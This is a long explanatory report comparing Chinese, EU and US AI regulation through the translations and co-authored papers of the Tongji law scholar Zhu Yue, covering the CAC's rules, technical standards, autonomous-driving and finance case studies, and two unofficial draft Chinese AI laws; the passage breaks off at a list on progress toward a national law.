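# Zhu Yue's comparison of Chinese, EU and US AI regulation

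## Zhu Yue's work and the three systems compared

Zhu Yue (朱悦) is an assistant professor at Tongji University Law School in Shanghai who translated the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act into Chinese and writes on how China regulates AI. Zhu's field is cyber and information law, according to *Yue Zhu*, an author profile in Internet Policy Review. China, the EU and the United States regulate AI in different legal forms. The EU has a single statute, the AI Act. China has a series of measures, most of them from one agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The United States has a growing body of state law and no general federal statute. The choice of form is a practical question in China, where the government is working on broader legislation and legal scholars disagree about how much of the European model to adopt.

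No known text by Zhu compares all three systems, so the comparison has to draw on several works, most of them co-authored.

### The works

Zhu's earliest works on the subject are translations of the EU's AI Act. Helen lists three Chinese versions by Zhu in *欧盟《人工智能法》(Artificial Intelligence Act)*, a shared wiki page of materials on the Act: one of the near-final draft, dated 19 January 2024, one of the text that the European Parliament passed, dated 14 March, and one of the final text, dated 15 May. The wiki's dates may be slightly off, since it dates the English draft two days later than Zhu's translation of it. The Act is dated 13 June 2024, so Zhu had worked through the whole text three times before it became law. Other Chinese versions existed, including one from the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. That institute led work on the Model AI Law, an unofficial draft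 Chinese statute, so the statute's drafters did not need Zhu's translation to know the Act.

Later in 2024, *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues ("the 2024 paper" from here on) surveyed Chinese AI law and technical standards, with case studies of autonomous driving and finance. Two of the five authors have the surname Zhu: Zhu Yue, the corresponding author, and Zhu Lingfeng, then a company data protection officer. All five declare equal contributions.

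The third work is "China's emerging regulation toward an open future for AI", which Zhu and nine co-authors published in *Science* in October 2025. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) identifies Zhu as the paper's first and co-corresponding author and says the paper describes Chinese regulation as a system of six pillars.

These works differ in how much they show about Zhu's own opinions. A translation shows only that the translator knows the text well. The 2024 paper and the *Science* article state joint positions, and nobody outside the two teams can tell which sentences are Zhu's. There is even less evidence of Zhu's views on US law, because Zhu has no known article, interview or talk devoted to it.

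In June 2026, Tongji Law School held a symposium on AI legislation with the Shanghai Collaborative Innovation Center of AI Social Governance, where the 2024 paper lists Zhu as a research fellow. According to Fudan University's *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026), Zhou Hanhua, a distinguished professor at Tongji, warned in a keynote at the symposium against blindly copying foreign practice. The account does not mention Zhu, but it suggests that a Tongji scholar who wanted to import the EU AI Act wholesale would meet resistance within the university.

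### Vertical and horizontal regulation

Writers on AI law often classify regulatory systems as horizontal or vertical. A horizontal system has one law that covers AI across all sectors, as the EU AI Act does. A vertical system has separate rules for particular AI technologies or uses, issued one at a time. A company that runs both a recommendation feed and a chatbot would follow one AI statute in the EU and two sets of rules in China.

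It is unclear who first contrasted "horizontal" with "vertical" AI regulation, but the contrast was in use by September 2024, when Sajduk and Dziwisz (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of AI Development Strategies*, called the EU's Act horizontal and China's approach vertical and technology-specific. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) draws the same contrast but describes Chinese regulation as vertical "but going horizontal". Zhu's 2024 paper uses neither word in its survey of Chinese law, where its terms are "fragmented" and "sectoral", although its abstract recommends "cross-sectoral consistency", which is much of what people want from a horizontal law. The contrast comes from other writers, so it would be wrong to credit it to Zhu.

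It is also a rough frame. The EU AI Act covers every sector, yet many of its heaviest duties depend on a list of specific uses. China's generative AI rules concern one technology, but that technology is used in every sector. Broader labels are rough too. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (April 2026), by the doctoral researcher Xiaotong Sun, starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's division into a market-driven United States, a rights-oriented EU and a state-led China. It then adds Wenlong Li's objection that such types hide the conflicts inside each system and the gap between legal texts and enforcement. Yao Xu of Fudan University goes further in a 2026 interview with Southern People Weekly, *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, and rejects "overly rigid labeling" of the three. Yao argues that looking at a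 law at one moment reveals little about the bargaining that keeps changing it, and the EU's record in 2026 supports this view.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets duties according to risk. 华东政法大学's *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告* (2026), a compliance guide for Chinese companies from the East China University of Political Science and Law, describes the law as of 16 July 2026 and divides it into the usual four tiers:

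- Prohibited practices include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons.
- High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need a conformity assessment under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). Others serve one of eight listed areas, among them employment, education, policing and border control (Annex III). Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight.
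- Transparency duties apply to chatbots, which must let people know that they are dealing with a machine, and to generators of synthetic content, whose output must carry a machine-readable mark. A high-risk system can owe these duties as well, so this is not strictly a separate tier.
- All other systems carry no additional obligations.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter. Their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Providers of open-source models are exempt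 from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission alone enforces the model rules, through its AI Office, and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7%.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies need to meet them were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 and Annex I products until 2 August 2028. The amendment also moved AI in machinery to product law and, from 2 December 2026, banned AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The rest of the timetable largely held. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability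 Rules* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the transparency duties and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

The high-risk regime is the best-known part of the Act, but under this timetable it has no enforcement record as of December 2026. Comparing it with Chinese rules already in force therefore means comparing the text of a law with how other rules work in practice.

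The Act also binds companies outside Europe if they place AI systems on the EU market, and it can apply when people in the EU use the output of a system that runs elsewhere. This reach contributes to what scholars call the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad. Firms may apply the European standard in all their markets because one standard costs less than several, and legislators may write similar rules into their own country's law.

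One can happen without the other. The East China University of Political Science and Law guide describes the first when it advises exporters that the compliance systems they build for Europe will be reusable elsewhere. Yao discusses the second, noting that later data protection laws drew heavily on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation but doubting that countries will copy European AI rules as readily. In *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗*, published the year the Act was adopted, Su and Shen (2024) thought that regulatory competition, grounded in industrial strength, might block the effect for AI.

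### The United States

As of April 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, but states were regulating AI themselves. Nearly 40 of them pursued AI-related legislation in 2025, according to the University of Turku comparison. California has gone furthest. SB 53 requires large AI developers to mitigate risks, AB 2602 covers digital replicas of people, and other rules apply anti-discrimination law to employment decisions made with AI. Li calls the state's influence over other regulators the "New California Effect". Most of these laws are vertical in the sense used above, each covering its own subject, but they come from a state legislature and state agencies rather than a national regulator.

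The main dispute is over preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation reached the Senate in a budget bill, and senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which requires the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considers "onerous" and a new task force under the Attorney General to challenge them. In a National Policy Framework released on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to legislate. States would keep control of consumer protection and their own procurement, but lose the power to regulate the development of models or to hold developers liable when third parties misuse them. The framework also discourages any new federal AI regulator, so a federal law on these lines would remove state rules without creating anything like the EU's AI Office. Yao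 doubts that the framework can win agreement even within the US, because preemption divides Republicans who care about states' rights.

### China

China regulates AI mainly through measures on single subjects. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media), generative AI, content labelling, ethics and human-like AI services. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace the early measures to specific Communist Party worries, first about feeds that displaced official news and then about convincing fabrications. The measures are connected, since the CAC built a registration system for algorithms under the early rules and adapted it for generative AI. The rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, also cover a single subject. Their fines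 stop at 200,000 yuan, according to a University of Cologne blog. That is tiny compared with the EU's fines, though regulators can also suspend a service.

China has begun to add more general law to these measures. An amended Cybersecurity Law brought AI into a national statute for the first time on 1 January 2026. In May the State Council, China's cabinet, said it was working on "comprehensive legislation", Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases*. In September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability under existing law, covering subjects from deepfakes to accidents involving autonomous vehicles, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication*. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, helped write the Scholars' Draft, a second unofficial AI bill. In April 2026 Zhang Linghan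 defended small, targeted rules over a "unified grand design", but also described them as a stage on the way to a more comprehensive framework.

The 2024 paper is blunter about China's existing statutes, which it places under the heading "Fragmented Laws". Commentators more often use "fragmented" to describe the United States. When Southern People Weekly asked Yao about the three models, for instance, its interviewer described the American one as "fragmented legislation" and the Chinese one as "agile governance". Wang and colleagues are referring both to general statutes, such as criminal and civil law, and to AI provisions scattered through laws and bills on other subjects, including finance, road traffic, the environment and academic degrees. They liken the range of these scattered provisions to that of the EU's Annex III.

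Fragmentation is a different problem in China than in the United States, though. Wang and colleagues describe Chinese law as a four-tier hierarchy with national legislation at the top, and they observe that provincial AI rules mostly repeat existing provisions and promote local industry without creating new norms. California's AI rules do create new norms, which is why the White House wants to displace them. The American dispute is over who may make the rules, a question China has largely settled. A national AI law could organize China's scattered provisions if legislators agreed on what to put in it.

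## Comparing the legal texts and technical standards

The documentary part of the 2024 paper surveys these scattered provisions. Wang and colleagues also published this survey separately in early 2025, as the first of two articles in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*. The survey compares Chinese law and technical standards with the EU's at several points. The United States comes up only as the home of large digital platforms.

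### The four tiers

In late 2024 Wang and colleagues found material on AI in all four tiers of Chinese law, though little of it near the top:

- Laws come from the National People's Congress, the national legislature. None was devoted to AI, though general criminal law covered fraud committed with it and some bills on other subjects had AI clauses.
- Administrative regulations come from the State Council. None dealt specifically with AI, but two overlapped with it. The regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025, cover personal data, content safety and algorithmic discrimination by large platforms. Regulations on protecting minors online address algorithmic addiction.
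- Departmental and local regulations come from central agencies and the provinces. The CAC's AI rules belong here.
- Normative documents rank lowest and fill gaps in the tiers above, on subjects such as biometric identification, social credit and financial regulation.

Chinese law limits the fines that an agency can set in its own regulations, which probably explains the low maximum fine under the rules on AI companions. Only higher-ranking rules could set fines as large as the EU's.

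The similarity that Wang and colleagues see between these clauses and Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, is mostly in the range of subjects covered. At least one of the subjects they cite, the environment, is not on the Annex III list. Even where the subjects match, the rules can differ. The Chinese degrees bill deals with students who use AI to write a dissertation, while Annex III covers systems that schools use to admit or grade students and places duties on the companies that supply them. All systems on the Annex III list are also subject to the same set of duties, whereas the Chinese clauses have no common set. The parallel shows where Chinese legislators have noticed AI, but a company could not use it to work out its obligations.

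### The CAC's three rules and the algorithm registry

For most companies the rules that matter are the CAC's, which took effect in March 2022, January 2023 and August 2023. Han Kun Law Offices (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide for businesses, summarizes them:

- The rules on recommendation algorithms cover news feeds, short video, search rankings and online shopping. Providers may not use a customer's habits to charge that customer an unreasonably different price. They must explain the basic logic of their recommendations and let users switch personalization off.
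- The rules on deep synthesis cover tools that generate text, voices, images or virtual people. They bind the companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. Anyone who offers face or voice editing must obtain separate consent for it.
- The rules on generative AI cover services that offer generated content to the public. Providers must record where their training data came from and whether its use was lawful. When they discover illegal output, they must deal with it and retrain the model to prevent more.

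All three Chinese regulations require filing and a security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", meaning roughly the power to influence what large numbers of people think or do. The EU's AI Act has no such test, and its obligations depend on a system's purpose or the computation used to train a model.

Providers that meet the Chinese test must enter their details in the algorithm registry before they launch. Wang and colleagues write that the registry held "over 2579 deep synthesis algorithms and generative AIs" by August 2024. Their footnote breaks the figure down into 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms, 446 information service algorithms, 188 generative AI services and 26 local entries. These add up to 2,579, but the description is wrong because the 446 information service algorithms are of the recommendation type. Without them the total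 is 2,133. Both totals count entries rather than products, since a single chatbot can need one filing for its algorithm and another for the service.

By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services, more than six times the 2024 figure, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They had registered another 955 applications with local CAC offices, a lighter procedure open to products that call a model already on file.

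### A public chatbot under both systems

A company that trains its own language model and offers the public a chatbot that answers questions and makes pictures has the following main duties as of December 2026.

| | China | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Security assessment, algorithm filing and generative AI filing, if the service could influence public opinion | No filing for an ordinary chatbot |
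| Training | Records of data sources and their legality | Model documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| Information for users | The model's name and filing number | Notice that they are dealing with a machine |
| Generated content | Visible labels, plus hidden labels in the file's metadata | Machine-readable marks, plus visible disclosure of deepfakes |
| Illegal output | Prompt action and retraining | No general duty, but a ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |

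The chatbot alone therefore falls under at least three Chinese measures: the rules on deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling. If the company added a personalized news feed, the recommendation rules would also apply.

Small changes to the product have different effects in the two systems. If the company built the chatbot on someone else's filed model, it could register locally in China instead of filing, while in the EU the model's developer would keep the duties for the model. If only the company's own staff used the chatbot, the Chinese generative AI rules would not apply, because the measures exempt services not offered to the public. If employers used it to screen job applicants, the EU's high-risk duties would apply from December 2027, but none of the CAC's three rules has a comparable category for hiring. If the chatbot became a virtual companion, China's 2026 rules on human-like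 AI would apply, whereas the AI Act has no separate category for companions.

The biggest difference is when regulators get involved. In China, they review a chatbot before it is released to the public. In the EU, an ordinary chatbot can launch without official review, and the authorities step in later if something is wrong.

### Technical standards

Many of these duties are vague until a technical standard specifies what they require. Chinese standards are either mandatory or recommended. Companies may ignore a recommended standard, but Wang and colleagues write that following one can bring a presumption of compliance or serve as favourable evidence in legal proceedings. They compare this with the EU's harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows a harmonised standard, EU law presumes that it meets the duties the standard covers.

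The two kinds of standard give companies a similar incentive, but the legal parallel is looser. The AI Act itself creates the European presumption, while Wang and colleagues cite no statute or judgment for the Chinese one. European companies also had no harmonised AI standards to follow in 2024.

Wang and colleagues also compare the two standards systems as a whole and conclude that the similarities "significantly outweigh the differences". Both systems combine domestic with international standards, tie them to existing law and set strict requirements for training data. Both also follow a sequence that the paper calls "Discover-Resolve-Verify". Standards in the discovery phase define terms and describe how AI systems fit together, those in the resolve phase deal with particular technologies and industries, and those in the verify phase address risk, security and ethics.

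This conclusion is based on two documents that are hard to compare: a 2024 Chinese government plan for developing AI industry standards, and a 2023 survey of existing standards by the EU's Joint Research Centre. The three-phase sequence is also general enough to fit almost any standards programme, and Wang and colleagues cite only the Chinese plan for it. The overlap on training data is more specific, so it is better evidence of similarity.

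Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to industrial strength. China's digital economy was worth 53.9 trillion yuan in 2023, or 42.8% of GDP, and the country has "super apps" such as WeChat and a lead in electric vehicles. The EU has no comparable platforms and, they say, less industrial demand for AI standards. This could well explain why China writes more standards for factories and vehicles. But they give no matching figures for the EU, and they don't discuss a simpler explanation that their summary of the Chinese plan suggests. The plan's stated priority is industrial growth, whereas the EU needs standards that help companies comply with a law on safety and fundamental rights. These different purposes would produce different standards even if the two industries were equally strong.

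Wang and colleagues expected China to have more than 50 domestic AI standards and over 20 international ones by 2026, figures that come from the government's plan. In October 2024 they had searched the national standards platform and found 35 published standards, of which only 11 were national and the rest industry or local. Later counts are much higher:

- In September 2025 the market regulator counted 30 national AI standards and 84 in preparation, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.
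- In June 2026 the national standards body said that China had issued more than 40 since the start of 2025, as TMTPost's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* reported.
- In August 2026 a vice-minister of industry spoke of nearly 200 "key" AI standards, according to Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026).

The officials counted different things, and the vice-minister did not define a "key" standard. But the 40 national standards since 2025 and the 11 from before October 2024 add up to more than 50, so China almost certainly met the domestic forecast. Many of these standards have little to do with legal compliance. TMTPost's examples include performance tests for servers and a grading scheme to expose devices falsely sold as intelligent, which fits the emphasis on industry.

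The international forecast is harder to judge. Wang Yueyang (2026) reports in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* that China is leading work on 78 international AI standards, 29 general and 49 for particular industries. That is far more than 20, but the figure counts standards China is leading work on rather than published ones, and international standards usually take two to three years. It is also unclear what the total refers to. In an account of the same announcement, *我国扎实推进人工智能国际标准化工作*, Wang Yiqun (2026) gives the same breakdown but uses 78 as the number of national standards China is promoting abroad.

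The announcement is also relevant to how similar the Chinese and European systems are. Wang Yiqun reported that Sun Wei, an official at the market regulator, said the EU had adopted a China-led international standard on AI data quality as an important basis for assessing compliance. If so, companies in both places may end up following the same text on training data, the point on which the 2024 comparison was strongest. Sun did not say whether following the standard creates a legal presumption of compliance in the EU, and adoption by a European standards body would not be enough to create one.

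### Chinese measures since the 2024 paper

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content were still a draft when Wang and colleagues were writing, and the final version took effect on 1 September 2025. According to HSF Kramer, services must put visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the metadata of all AI-generated files. Platforms must check for the labels, app stores must ask developers whether their products generate content, and users must declare AI-generated material when they post it. The AI Act places similar marking duties on the company that generates the content, but not on everyone who passes it on.

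The labelling rules support the claim that Chinese AI law relies on standards, but they weaken the analogy with the EU. Their technical details are in GB 45438-2025, which is a mandatory standard according to SESEC, the office of a European standards expert in China. The EU's harmonised standards are voluntary, and a company can try to show compliance with the AI Act by other means.

The July 2026 rules on human-like AI cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They are narrower than the generative AI rules, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes, and exclude customer service, office assistants and education. Providers must assess security at launch and again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Han Kun. They may not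 offer virtual intimate relationships to minors, and they must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user threatens suicide. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that users must also get a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

These rules show how the tiers are connected. Article 1 names three national laws and the State Council's regulations on minors as the basis for the measures (Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). Providers must also label their output, so a companion app has to comply with the labelling rules and GB 45438-2025.

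Legal 500 calls this way of legislating the "small-incision" approach, and it has continued through 2026, with more agencies involved:

- Ten departments issued trial measures on ethics review on 2 April, according to Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. Outside experts must review systems that strongly affect users' emotions or health, models that can steer public opinion, and highly autonomous systems in safety-sensitive settings.
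- The CAC published draft rules on "digital humans", such as virtual presenters, which would have to carry a label for as long as they are on screen.
- The industry ministry issued a notice on 6 November about phones and other devices with built-in AI agents. Upgrades to an agent need an expert evaluation before they reach users, Xinhua reported.
- The National Data Administration opened a consultation on 26 November on 12 measures about data for AI, including property rights in training data, according to Xinhua.

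Wang and colleagues' focus on the CAC is less accurate now than it was in 2024. Their description of the regulation as "fragmented" has held up better, although the ethics measures are a partial exception. These measures apply to universities, hospitals and companies in any sector and single out a few kinds of high-risk AI, which is closer to the European method than anything in the CAC's three rules. According to Han Kun, they also waive the expert review for systems that have completed a CAC filing that included an ethics review. The waiver is a small example of the cross-sectoral consistency that Wang and colleagues recommended.

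### Enforcement

Documents like these do not show how strictly officials apply them. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare official documents from eight jurisdictions, including China, the EU and the United States, and say that their method does not estimate enforcement success. The same limit applies to the 2024 paper's survey. The registry figures, for instance, count completed filings but do not show how many applications the CAC rejected, how long it took to review them or what it asked companies to change, which would show how demanding the system is.

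Some Chinese enforcement also happens in campaigns that people would not expect from reading the rules. According to HSF Kramer, one that began in April 2025 had removed more than 3,500 AI products and penalized or closed over 3,700 accounts by 20 June.

Companies can react before regulators act. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customized AI agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps ahead of the July 2026 rules. The rules exempt task-oriented services, so the companies may have withdrawn more than the text required, or they may have decided that checking every user-made character was not worth the cost. Of the 133 generative AI services that completed filing in September and October 2026, the CAC listed only one as offering human-like interaction.

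## Sector case studies and the draft Chinese AI laws

The rest of the 2024 paper is about how Chinese AI regulation develops over time. Wang and colleagues trace the rules for autonomous driving and finance, compare the Model AI Law with the Scholars' Draft, and end by recommending an approach to legislation.

### Autonomous driving

Wang and colleagues call China's method for regulating autonomous vehicles "pilot-first, phased implementation". Cities try out rules, and national rules follow. They divide the history into three periods.

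Before 2018, the Chinese government mostly promoted research. The State Council's 2017 AI plan made autonomous driving a priority industry, but companies had no dedicated rules for testing on public roads until the end of that year.

From 2018 to 2021, local governments opened roads for testing. Beijing went first, with rules on how companies could test and who was liable. Wang and colleagues date these rules to 2018 in their main text and to December 2017 in their table, and the document they cite supports the December 2017 date. Shanghai followed in February 2018 with more detailed conditions for applicants, grounds for suspending or cancelling a test, and separate provisions on traffic violations and accidents. In April 2018 three national ministries issued common testing rules.

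Since 2021 China has focused on national standards and commercial use. A national standard defined the levels of driving automation, and the ministries extended their testing rules to trial services carrying passengers and freight. In June 2022 Shenzhen passed China's first comprehensive legislation on autonomous vehicles, which gave driverless cars a clear legal basis in the city. A national pilot followed in November 2023 for cars at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the car needs no driver under set conditions. The transport ministry's guidelines for commercial services let a remote safety officer supervise fully autonomous vehicles in designated areas.

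By August 2024 the authorities had issued over 16,000 test permits and opened more than 32,000 kilometres of public roads for testing. Commercial services such as Baidu's had completed over six million orders in ten cities. Testing grew quickly, but Wang and colleagues give no accident rates, so these figures are not evidence that the rules kept people safe.

The dates also raise doubts about how much the national rules drew on local experience. The ministries issued their testing rules only two months after Shanghai, too soon to have learned much from its tests. Shenzhen is a better example of local influence, because its ordinance came 17 months before the national pilot. Wang and colleagues write that the ordinance "significantly influenced" later regulation, but they do not name a national provision that came from it.

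Events since 2024 fit their account better. In August 2026 the legislature began reviewing a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for handling any traffic violation while the car is driving itself, Xinhua reports in *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026). If the revision passes, regulation of autonomous driving will have gone from city testing rules to a national statute in about nine years.

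### Finance and the limits of two cases

Finance went in nearly the opposite direction. Robo-advisors, programs that recommend or manage investments, appeared in China in 2014 under loose rules. After repeated failures, regulators tightened the requirements from 2016 onward and eventually closed nearly all robo-advisors run by independent companies. Banks could keep theirs only under strict limits. Regulators were more cautious with automated trading and lending. Rules from 2024 require reporting and monitoring of automated trading, and in lending regulators emphasize compliance and systemic risk. In 2023 the central bank issued guidance on what financial companies should disclose about their algorithms.

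Wang and colleagues describe China's regulation of robo-advisors as a shift from permissive to "iterative" governance. A less generous description is that regulators let the market grow with little oversight and then shut most of it down, so that independent robo-advisors lost most of their freedom. Rules for self-driving cars loosened instead, with companies needing permission to test from the start and gradually being allowed to do more. Both sectors were regulated in phases, so a company cannot tell from that pattern alone whether the next phase will be looser or stricter.

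The two cases show that some Chinese regulators work by trial and revision, and that agencies other than the CAC write important AI rules. But they are weak evidence about the whole system. Both industries had established regulators before AI arrived, which is not true of chatbots or AI companions. Cities can also restrict test cars to certain roads, but a chatbot launched in Shenzhen is immediately available everywhere else, so a local pilot would be much harder to run.

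The cases also cannot show that the method is distinctively Chinese. Wang and colleagues set out to explain what distinguishes Chinese legislation on autonomous driving, but they do not compare it with any other country's.

### The two unofficial drafts

The Model AI Law first appeared in August 2023 and had reached version 2.0 by April 2024. In March 2024, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) published the Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Its seven drafters came from six universities and a telecommunications research academy.

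| | Model AI Law | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A national AI authority, with an ethics committee to advise it | Existing departments, each in its own field, under a national coordination mechanism |
| Licensing | A government permit for activities on a "negative list" | No general permit, but licences where other laws require them |
| Risk tiers | Permits for listed activities and simpler registration for the rest | Extra duties for "critical AI" and special rules for uses such as medicine and driving |
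| Open source | No rule mentioned by Wang and colleagues | Free and open-source AI is outside the law |
| Liability | Duties depend on a company's role, with exemptions for active compliance | Providers pay if they breached their duties; for critical AI, they must prove they were not at fault |

Wang and colleagues describe the Model AI Law as centralised and precautionary and the Scholars' Draft as tiered and flexible. This is accurate about the regulator but oversimplifies the rest, because the Model AI Law's negative list is itself a system of tiers. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI wrote that the way the list differentiates by risk somewhat resembles the EU AI Act. He added that version 1.0 did not explain how officials would draw up the list. The draft could therefore be strict or lenient depending on what they put on it.

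The Scholars' Draft is less permissive than Wang and colleagues suggest when they write that it requires compliance "only after an entity is designated" as critical AI. Article 42 requires every developer and provider to assess security risks before offering a product, and Article 48 requires labels on AI output whether or not the system is critical. Article 75 requires licences for autonomous vehicles.

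The difference is clearest for a company with a large foundation model, a general model on which other products are built. Under the Model AI Law, if regulators had put such models on the list, the company would need a permit before developing or releasing one. Version 1.0 would also require a yearly "social responsibility report" from a body made up mostly of outside members. Under the Scholars' Draft, the company could assess the risks itself and release the model. If officials then designated the model as critical because of its computing power, size or number of users, the company would have to register within seven working days and repeat the risk assessment every year. But if the model powered a public chatbot, the company would probably still need to file with the CAC before release, because Article 53 preserves registration requirements in other laws and regulations.

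If the model were free and open source, Article 95 would exempt it from the whole law. This goes further than the EU AI Act's partial exemption for open-source models. Article 90 makes foundation-model providers share liability when they knowingly let others misuse their models, but it exempts open-source models. Article 95 would make much of that exemption unnecessary. Wang and colleagues do not discuss open source in either draft, although the *Science* article later drew on both texts.

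The Scholars' Draft would make it easier for victims of critical AI to win compensation, because they would not have to prove what went wrong inside the company. Courts could also award punitive damages against anyone who knew of a serious safety risk and failed to act. Regulators could fine serious violations up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, which is far above the maximum under the rules on AI companions and much closer to the EU's penalties. Companies that cooperated and had an effective compliance system could have their penalties reduced or waived.

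It is unclear how much influence either draft will have. Wang and colleagues say that experts have substantially shaped Chinese legislation, citing the Personal Information Protection Law. But Graham Webster recounts in DigiChina's forum that a team working for a government office produced a draft of that law in 2005, and the project then stalled for years. By the time legislators returned to it, technology had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. The two AI drafts could also become outdated, since AI is changing faster and both are already more than two years old.

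### Phased legislation

Wang and colleagues do not choose between the drafts. They recommend three things that China could do while it works towards a unified law:

- Courts and agencies would first adapt existing law through interpretation and guidance.
- Regional governments would test new rules under delegated powers, and national legislators would use the results.
- The national government would pass small, targeted measures for urgent problems while gradually developing a comprehensive law.

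The reasoning is that legislators know too little about AI to write detailed permanent rules now, and that early rules can supply the missing evidence. The drawback is inconsistency, since each new measure can bring its own definitions and filing procedures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not say when China should stop adding measures and combine them.

Another weakness of the second recommendation is that it depends on local governments trying something new, while Wang and colleagues found that provincial AI rules mostly repeat existing provisions. Shenzhen's driving ordinance is their best counterexample, but Shenzhen is a special economic zone with wider legislative powers than most cities. Other regions would need similar powers and a reason to use them to follow its example.

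The proposal did not originate in the paper either. A footnote in the paper credits a July 2024 news report by Fan Wenyang on an expert's plan for phased legislation. Zhu and the other authors endorsed the idea, but the evidence does not show that any of them devised it.

### What to borrow and what to avoid

In their conclusion, Zhu and the co-authors advise China to draw on "international best practices" without naming a foreign law to copy or reject, so most of their views on the EU have to be inferred. They hold the positions below jointly.

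| Design choice | Position | Explicit advice or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted rules first, with a comprehensive law developed gradually | Adopt | Explicit |
| Local pilots under delegated powers | Adopt | Explicit |
| Consistent rules across sectors | Adopt | Explicit |
| Compatibility with other countries' AI rules | Adopt | Explicit, but with no foreign provision named |
| Heavier duties for riskier AI, as in the EU | Borrow | Inference from their favourable account of both drafts |
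| A complete statute in one step, as in the EU | Avoid | Inference from their advice to legislate in phases |
| Official approval before launch for a wide range of AI | Avoid | Inference from their praise for the Scholars' Draft |
| A single national AI regulator | None | They describe the proposal without endorsing it |
| Any feature of US law | None | They make no recommendation |

The inference about approval before launch is the weakest. Wang and colleagues praise the Scholars' Draft for reducing the burden on companies at an early stage, but they also credit the Model AI Law's negative list with focusing oversight where it is most needed. They call the two approaches "divergent but complementary", so their view could still allow permits in a few dangerous areas.

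The inference about risk tiers is stronger, and it conflicts with the view of Zhou Guangquan, dean of Tsinghua University Law School and a vice-chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee. In April 2025, Zhou told a forum in Beijing that China needed AI regulation but had no immediate need for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Zhou was also reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach.

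Zhou Guangquan's position on timing matches the paper's. Their positions on content may differ, since both unofficial drafts vary a company's duties according to risk. But a legislator could reject the EU's particular categories and still accept that a surgical robot needs stricter rules than a spelling checker. If that was Zhou's view, he might accept a law based on the Scholars' Draft, because the draft groups AI differently from the EU and relies mainly on existing regulators.

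### Progress toward a national law

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. The legislature's own 2024 plan was vaguer and mentioned only projects on the "healthy development" of AI. Wang and colleagues took the repeated listings as a sign of sustained commitment. Repeated listings can also mean that a project is late, and the next two years gave some support to both readings:

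- The legislature's committee reports for 2025 contained no meaningful update on the AI law, according to Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.
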